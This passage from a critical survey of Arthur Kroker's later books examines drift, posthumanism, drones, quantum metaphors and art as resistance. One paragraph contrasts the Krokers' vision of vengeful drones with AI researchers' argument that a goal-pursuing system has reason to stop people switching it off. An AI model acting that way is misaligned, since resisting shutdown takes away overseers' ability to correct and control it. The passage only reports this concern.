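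The crowd at the billboard turned an advertisement into an outing. That use was unplanned, but it wasn't drift in the biologist's sense, which is change that happens when usefulness makes no difference. The hashtag, for example, which a Twitter user proposed in 2007 and the company later adopted, spread because people found it useful, which biologists call selection.

A worse problem with the Krokers' biology is that they quote a genetics dictionary's definition of *neutral* mutation as a definition of "neural mutation", then write at length about the human nervous system fusing with digital networks. Neutral mutations neither help nor harm an organism, so they spread or vanish by luck, and they have nothing to do with nerves. The Krokers may have intended a pun, but they never say so, and several pages of the essay depend on the word being "neural".

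Drift is still a better metaphor than the will to technology because it allows for accidents and for people who use a device in ways its makers never wanted.

### *Body Drift*

In *Body Drift* (2012), Kroker applied the word "drift" to the human body. He argues that people no longer inhabit a single body in any meaningful sense, but many: imaginary, sexualised, disciplined, gendered, labouring and technologically augmented ones. A nurse is a unit of labour on a hospital's rota, a set of results in her own doctor's database, a face for a border camera to match and perhaps a character in an online game. Different people and systems set the rules for each body, and the rules change at different speeds. Kroker describes the body as drifting rather than fixed because nobody directs these changes and there is no original body to return to.

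He bases his case on three American theorists, and told Maravelis that each continues the work of one of the thinkers in his 2004 book.

The philosopher Judith Butler argued that gender comes from what people repeatedly do under social pressure, not from an inner essence. The same pressure makes some bodies easy to recognise as normal and shuts others out. Kroker takes from this the idea that the body is *contingent*, meaning that it could have been otherwise. He pairs Butler with Nietzsche, who thought that conscience begins when people turn their aggression on themselves, and says that Butler has gone furthest in exploring what happens when power turns inward. He also values Butler's later writing on war, which is about whose lives count as worth mourning.

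Katherine Hayles, a literary critic trained in chemistry, contributes *complexity*. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) she traced how post-war scientists came to treat information as something that could exist without a body, which made it easy to equate people with computers. She objected to that step but did not reject the technology. Kroker compares her to Heidegger because she considers both its dangers and its possibilities.

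Donna Haraway, a historian of science, contributes *hybridity*. Her "Cyborg Manifesto" of 1985 used the cyborg, part organism and part machine, to attack the idea that nature assigns women a fixed identity. Later she wrote about "companion species", such as dogs and people, which have shaped each other for thousands of years. Kroker thinks this way of seeing life will define the century. He says Haraway listens for resistance among "the intimations of deprival", a phrase of George Grant's that Kroker was still using nearly thirty years after *Technology and the Canadian Mind*.

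Kroker's least convincing pairing is Haraway with Marx. He says that her "informatics of domination" condenses Marx's commodity fetishism. The two ideas are compatible, but Marx was describing how relations between people come to look like relations between things, while Haraway was describing a shift from old industrial hierarchies to control through information networks.

A more basic difficulty is that Kroker wants to leave the single body behind, but his politics depends on it more than his theory allows. He told Maravelis that the evidence of crisis includes disappeared bodies and undocumented people. A border guard who stops an undocumented migrant stops one particular body, which gets cold and hungry, and having other bodies in Kroker's sense doesn't help the migrant leave.

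Christopher, in *Beyond the Body with Rosi Braidotti*, avoids the difficulty by reading Kroker as arguing partly that the body has kept its importance when many people expected technology to make it marginal. Christopher compares this with remote work, which lets people work from anywhere and so makes their location matter more. Garrett, who runs the London art organisation Furtherfield, was warmer still and found the book even more relevant three years after it appeared. But Garrett had long drawn on Butler, Hayles and Haraway, and spends more of the review agreeing with them than testing what Kroker does with their ideas.

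### *Exits to the Posthuman Future*

In *Exits to the Posthuman Future* (2014), Kroker placed drift in a sequence, after acceleration and before crash. Aaron Landry, who taught at Humber College in Toronto, gives the fullest scholarly account in *Arthur Kroker, Exits to the Posthuman Future*. Landry explains that Kroker's central claim is that the power of technology "turns back on itself" and undermines things people took for granted, such as privacy and the idea of a separate self.

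The chapter on acceleration is about minds and senses that reach further than they used to. Kroker takes up the journalist Susan Dominus's account of conjoined twins whose brains are joined by a bridge of tissue, so that one seems to see what the other is looking at. He asks whether this is what being human now means for everybody. He also discusses the artist Wafaa Bilal, who had a camera fixed to the back of his head to take and upload a picture every minute. Bilal wanted to show that people are often mentally elsewhere. His body rejected part of the mount within months, and surgeons had to remove it.

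Drift takes over when speed no longer leads anywhere in particular. Kroker gives a chapter each to code, history, archive, screen and media. The code chapter shares its title with the 2010 essay. In the archive chapter he argues that continuous recording will trap people in an echo chamber of their own past, and that what an archive leaves out often matters most. This is an advance on *Spasm*, where he worried mainly about what happens to the fragments people keep.

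Crash is the part about collapse, and its opening chapter, on drones, grew out of a lecture that Kroker gave in San Diego in April 2012. He agrees with Heidegger that technology has always shaped human identity, but objects that Heidegger missed how human beings also shape technology. He reasons that drones will therefore become more like their makers and acquire something like feelings, while people become more like drones. He calls this the "age of perverse drones".

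Landry says that Kroker fails to ground this future, and this criticism is right about the machines. The fact that people design drones does not mean that drones will feel anything. The other half of the prediction is easier to believe. By 2012, American drone crews in Nevada had spent years watching people on the other side of the world through a camera, sometimes killing them, and driving home after the shift.

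The next chapter is more solid because Kroker works from Barack Obama's speeches, so readers can check his interpretation against them. He reads the speeches as statements of "Guardian Liberalism", a politics that joins remote, technical violence to an absolute sense of good and evil. Obama admired Gandhi and Martin Luther King but held that non-violence cannot always stop evil, and he defended some wars as just. Kroker finds a tragic view of politics in this.

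Late in the book Kroker complains that "sustainability" now means so little that a company can use it to defend almost any profitable project. He prefers "the Earth's blanket", an idea from Indigenous peoples of the Pacific Northwest that he takes from the ethnobotanist Nancy Turner, a colleague at Victoria. He argues that if the earth is a blanket, fracking is morally indefensible. The metaphor will not persuade anyone who does not already accept it, but it is the kind of regional thought he had praised in Winnipeg.

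### Welcome or fear

Kroker thinks the posthuman has already arrived, so he neither welcomes it nor hopes to prevent it. Landry calls *Exits* "neither utopian nor dystopian". Kroker leaves open whether people will face abandonment and inertia or develop a "posthuman imagination" that helps them understand the full complexity of life. But his examples tend towards dread. Writing about printed organs, he concedes the medical benefits and then imagines a species of the living dead that keeps replacing its parts.

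Unlike the transhumanists, Kroker has no programme. Garrett contrasts him with Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who predicts a "Singularity" in which machine intelligence will far surpass human intelligence and merge with it. Critical posthumanists, in Garrett's account, want women and grassroots groups to have a say in how technology develops. Kroker's own objection to transhumanism goes further. In *Code Drift*, Kroker and Kroker suspected that the feeling of having leaped beyond the human might be only the latest of many "escapist fables". Kroker sees nowhere to escape to, and he thinks the same technology that extends a body also exposes it.

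### Can anyone test this?

Landry's main complaint is about the writing. He thinks an oracular style like McLuhan's makes some sense for a subject so frenzied and many-sided, but that it often leaves a reader unsure what Kroker is arguing for. He adds that Kroker tends to collapse different thinkers' concepts into a single thought, as the match between Haraway and Marx shows. Landry recommends the book only to specialists who already know McLuhan, Foucault and Virilio. The publisher's endorsements are much kinder, but some come from people with ties to Kroker. Hayles, one of the three heroes of *Body Drift*, called *Exits* a "crucially important synthesis", and Bruce Sterling, who sat on CTheory's board, thought it Kroker's most humane book.

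Kroker's best defence of the style is in *Hyper-Heidegger*. Heidegger had warned that nobody can think about technology from outside it, so even a critic's careful reasoning may be one more technical procedure. Kroker admired him for writing in a way that adopted the workings of what he described. The Krokers made a similar case in *Code Drift*, where they wanted artists, poets and hackers to supply what the technical language of computing leaves out.

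The warning is serious, but it applies to every kind of prose. If technology has compromised plain argument, it has presumably compromised incantation too, and Kroker gives no reason to think that feverish writing escapes technology's influence any better than calm writing does. A writer can also describe a turbulent subject clearly, as meteorologists do with storms.

A more modest defence would treat the books as McLuhan treated his own aphorisms, as probes, and judge them by what they help readers notice. Some of Kroker's ideas do well by that standard. In *Code Drift* the Krokers describe people as "tethered to mobility", meaning that the more mobile the device, the more fixed the body that keeps stopping to check it. They compare them to retired gamblers in a casino who wear cards around their necks that plug into the slot machines. Anyone could test the idea by watching a street corner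 for an hour, and researchers could measure how long people stand still and how often they look up. A few pages later the Krokers announce that data has become "an exhausted nihilist", a claim that no such observation could test.

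## Artificial intelligence, the last books and present standing, 2015 to 2026

### The end of CTheory and of the partnership

CTheory stopped publishing in 2017, after 24 years, and apparently did little to mark the end. The following spring, an obituary of Marilouise Kroker on the website of the funeral home McCall Gardens (2018) still described the journal as running "to the present". The history on CTheory's site gives no closing date either, and the editors left up their instructions for submitting an article. The University of Victoria's libraries hold the archive of more than 600 essays, reviews and interviews, along with the back issues of CJPST. Inba Kehoe, a librarian, and Jennifer Zilm, a summer student, did the archiving, and the result is free to read.

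Marilouise Kroker died on 22 May 2018, aged 74, after a short illness. Dion Dennis, who wrote for CTheory and served as an editorial reader, recalled in a note under her obituary that their conversations were only ever about ideas and that her editorial comments were always perceptive. This suggests that she worked on the arguments as well as on running the journal.

Ferro and Murray (2018) collected tributes in *In memory of Marilouise Kroker 1943-2018*, a thread on -empyre-, a mailing list for media artists. Most of the contributors were friends, but the critic Brian Holmes had never met either of the Krokers, which makes him a better witness. Holmes (2018) called their work the prehistory of his own political writing on the internet, and compared their place in theory to the novelist William Burroughs's place in literature. He also wrote that most latecomers would never glimpse this "subterranean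 influence", and that he had only dimly known of it himself. Influence that people do not know about leaves few citations, so his claim is hard to confirm or refute.

The Krokers' influence on the artist Ricardo Dominguez is easier to trace. Dominguez (2018) recalled that in the 1980s he worked in a bookshop in Tallahassee, Florida, and spent his lunch breaks in a university library, pulling journals off the shelves at random. He found CJPST this way and took it to Critical Art Ensemble, the collective he belonged to. He later met the Krokers at a conference where he was selling their books. Marilouise Kroker worked with him on the first piece he published under his own name, a CTheory essay on "Digital Zapatismo", named after the Zapatista rebels in southern Mexico. In 1998 his next group, Electronic Disturbance Theater, released a program that let the rebels' supporters flood Mexican government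 websites with requests, much as a sit-in fills a building. Dominguez helped invent this tactic, and the Krokers' contribution was to encourage him and publish his work.

Renate Ferro, an artist, and her partner Timothy Murray, a professor of comparative literature at Cornell University, kept their projects separate until they saw the Krokers share theirs. After a residency at Cornell in 1998 and 1999, the Krokers and Murray produced CTHEORY Multimedia, a series of web art with issues on the human genome project, digital terror and noise. Cornell's library hosted the series, and readers could still open the issues in 2018. The residency also produced a pirate internet radio programme, which Cornell soon shut down for fear of copyright claims.

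### *Technologies of the New Real*

Three years after Marilouise Kroker's death, the University of Toronto Press published *Technologies of the New Real* (Kroker and Kroker, 2021) under both names. The Krokers use "new real" to mean a reality in which robotics, surveillance, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence blend machines, bodies and feelings. The subtitle, *Viral Contagion and Death of the Social*, returns to Baudrillard's thesis from *The Postmodern Scene*. By October 2021 the thesis could sound almost literal, since much of the world had spent months meeting on screens. But lockdown also showed how badly people missed one another, which seems to count against the claim that the social had already died.

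The four main chapters cover do-it-yourself bodies, surveillance, drones and robots. The title of the last, "Robots Trekking Across the Uncanny Valley", refers to the Japanese engineer Masahiro Mori's 1970 proposal that people warm to a robot as it becomes more lifelike, then recoil when it looks almost but not quite human. The valley is the dip in their feelings. A robot could cross the valley by becoming more convincing, or people could get used to it. The second would fit the idea of a new real better, because the change would be in people.

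The press describes synthetic biology, the design of organisms and their parts, as "merging with artificial intelligence", and there is a solid basis for this. In 2020 researchers at the University of Vermont and Tufts University reported using an evolutionary algorithm, a search program that keeps and varies its best results, to design tiny bodies in simulation. They then built some of the designs from frog skin and heart cells, and the clusters crawled across a dish. Being designed by a computer did not make these clusters intelligent, however. In their epilogue the Krokers announce an "upsurge of the blended mind". To support this claim, they would need evidence about minds, such as a study of how people's memory or judgement changes when they rely on a machine.

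### Drones

The Krokers worked on drones for longer than on any other autonomous machine. In 2012 they lectured and showed videos about them at Drones at Home, an exhibition in San Diego that Dominguez helped curate. In 2016 they published a chapter called "Dreaming with Drones", and they reused the title in the 2021 book.

In *Night Sky Drones*, Kroker and Kroker (2014) start their argument from power, which they claim is now "space-bound", working from the air and everywhere at once. They argue that it reduces time to little more than a coordinate on a network, which they think is what people mean by "real-time". The terms are close to those of Innis, who wanted memory and tradition to balance control over space. Drones tip that balance about as far as possible towards control over space, since they watch from the sky, send pictures to distant archives and can kill whatever their operators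 pick out. In the 2016 chapter the Krokers cite the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who traced modern terror to the gas attacks of 1915, when an army first attacked the air its enemies were breathing.

The Krokers think that in gaining this reach, power that works from the sky may lose its grip on "the time of duration", the slow, lived time of bodies and places. A camera can show how many trucks are in a convoy but not why people are travelling together. In December 2013 an American drone fired on a wedding procession in Yemen and killed twelve men. American officials called the dead militants, while human rights investigators concluded that some or all of them may have been civilians. If the investigators were right, the Americans lacked the kind of knowledge the Krokers have in mind, but they were still able to kill people in the convoy.

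Kroker and Kroker then imagine a distant future in which empires have collapsed and people have abandoned borders in a rush for scarce resources. Fully automated drones, long forgotten by their ground command, still circle "on the hunt for humans". A historian looking back asks whether people who brought the drones home from their wars had released a surveillance system under political control or a new species "with a score to settle against its human inventors".

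The Krokers treat two separate fears as one. A machine needs no feelings to keep carrying out an order after everyone who gave it has gone. Land mines already do this, and kill people decades after a war. It would be harder for drones, because somebody has to refuel and repair them. A machine would need motives to hold a grudge, and the Krokers do not explain where a drone would get them. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI generally do not assume that machines will hold grudges. They argue that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off.

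The drone's grudge may be figurative. Arthur and Marilouise Kroker invoke hubris and nemesis, the arrogance and retribution of Greek myth, and say that technology has never lost its connection with religion and mythology. In the abstract of the 2016 chapter, they write of a "dystopian subjectivity invested in drones", which suggests that people gave the drones this subjectivity. The avenging drone would then be like the pregnant robot in *Hacking the Future*, a picture of what people fear now. This reading is the better one but not certain, because Kroker had argued in earnest in *Exits* that drones would acquire something like feelings.

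### *The Quantum Revolution*

Kroker wrote his next book, *The Quantum Revolution* (Kroker and Cook, 2023), with David Cook, his co-author on *The Postmodern Scene* 37 years earlier. Much of it has the form of *Panic Encyclopedia*, with an A to Z of "street scenes" that runs from "Art of the Fourth Dimension" to "Zoom Kids". They call this part "particle poetics". Another part, "wave aesthetics", is mostly about artists. The epilogue is titled "I Stepped into The Future and It Was Now", in reply to the preface to *Technologies of the New Real*, which was titled "I Stepped into the Future and It Wasn't There".

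Kroker and Cook call people today the first inhabitants of the "quantum zone", their term for digital life as fast, entangled and full of things that are two things at once. They argue that ideas from mathematics, astrophysics and genetics have entered everyday consciousness unnoticed through digital devices, and have shaped how people behave and see themselves.

The particles and waves come from a famous experiment in which physicists fire electrons one at a time at a barrier with two slits. Each electron lands at a single point on the screen behind, as a particle would, but over time the points build up into the stripes that waves passing through both slits would produce. If a detector records which slit each electron went through, the stripes disappear. Entanglement is a different effect, in which two particles with a shared origin can give matching results when physicists measure them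 far apart. The results match more closely than any instructions carried from the start could explain.

Kroker and Cook say that they draw on the "quantum imaginary", roughly the stock of images that the physics has supplied, and as long as they do only that, they are using a metaphor. The statement that scientific ideas have shaped people's behaviour and identity is a causal claim, and a doubtful one. Most people who use a phone could not say what entanglement is. Engineers need quantum physics to design the transistors in phones, but they also needed it for the transistor radios of the 1950s, and nobody thinks that the owners of those radios lived in a quantum zone.

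Entanglement fails as a metaphor for digital networks in an important respect, because networks exist to send messages and nobody can send one using entangled particles alone. Many of the book's other borrowed terms have little to do with quantum physics. "Blue stragglers" are stars that look too young for their cluster, and "sun dogs" are bright patches that ice crystals make on either side of the sun. However, Kroker and Cook do not insist that they mean all these terms literally, as the Krokers did with genetic drift.

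Duality works better. A child in an online lesson is both at home and at school, and which one counts may depend on whether the camera is on. The parallel with the detector at the slits is neat, although the child's situation can be described well without physics.

Kroker and Cook treat art as the "gateway" to this way of seeing. The first artist they discuss, under the heading of duality, is Rebecca Belmore, an Anishinaabe artist from Ontario. Her work suits that theme. In 2017 she set a tent carved from marble on a hill facing the Acropolis in Athens, and a viewer has to keep in mind both the temporary refugee shelter it depicts and the monuments its material recalls.

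### Who gains, and who can resist

*Data Trash* identified the virtual class as the group that gains from new machines. *Night Sky Drones* is vaguer, because the beneficiary is "power" and the Krokers name no commander, agency or manufacturer. They still wrote about economics, and the 2021 book has a chapter called "Power under Surveillance, Capitalism under Suspicion". But the older theory is more useful for thinking about generative AI. Kroker and Weinstein had written that people would pay for information with information, and companies later trained chatbots on enormous amounts of text that people had put online for other reasons.

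Kroker does not appear to have taken a public position on chatbots, AI regulation or current arguments about catastrophic risk from AI, though he may have discussed them in a lecture or an interview that drew no notice. *The Quantum Revolution* came out eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and has sections called "AI Goes Psychic" and "Baby Algorithms at Warp Speed", but these titles do not show where he stands on these subjects. His views on them also cannot be inferred from his general pessimism, which is compatible with almost any policy.

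He is more definite about resistance, and his answer is mostly art. The second half of "Dreaming with Drones" is about artworks meant to awaken "critical awareness and affective conscience". A work from 2014 shows how this might happen, though the Krokers may not have had it in mind. A group of artists spread a huge portrait of a child across a field in north-west Pakistan so that a drone crew would see a face instead of a dot. The picture circulated widely in the press, but it is hard to find out whether it ever made an operator hesitate.

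*The Quantum Revolution* is also political. Its part on wave aesthetics is subtitled "Art of Resurgence", and Kroker and Cook include *Indian Act* by Nadia Myre, an Algonquin artist in Montreal. Myre and more than 200 helpers sewed glass beads over the pages of the Canadian law of the same name, which has governed First Nations people since 1876, until nobody could read it. Kroker had written about Indigenous resistance before. His 1994 essay "The Mohawk Refusal" appeared again in 2010 in a book marking twenty years since the Mohawk blockade near Oka, Quebec.

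Kroker and Cook also write about Fairy Creek, a valley on Vancouver Island where protesters blocked logging roads to protect old-growth forest. In June 2021 the provincial government agreed to a request from three First Nations to suspend old-growth logging there for two years. This kind of resistance is more concrete than changing how people see, because it stopped logging for a while. Kroker's case for art needs to explain how a change in perception leads to a blockade, a vote or a law, and Dominguez's electronic sit-ins would have been a good example to examine.

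### Standing in 2026

The University of Victoria lists Kroker as adjunct professor and professor emeritus of political science, so he has retired from his regular post but keeps a formal link with the department. The publisher's biography for the 2023 book gives the same titles and adds that he directs PACTAC. Other pages on the university's site are out of date. One still lists him as professor and includes no book newer than 2014. Another, *Arthur Kroker*, still lists him as holding the Canada Research Chair and seems to date from about 2008. By then eleven of his books had been translated, into languages including German, Italian, Japanese and Croatian.

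His influence is easiest to see among artists who worked with him and now teach. Jackson 2Bears, who made the art and sound for the Krokers' drone video, holds a Canada Research Chair of his own at the University of Lethbridge, and Dominguez is a professor of visual arts in San Diego. Both endorsed the book by Kroker and Cook, as did Murray, who found in it "a recipe of insurgent hopefulness", though few people had called Kroker hopeful before. But all three are old collaborators, and neither of his last two books seems to have attracted much attention from scholars who hadn't worked with him.
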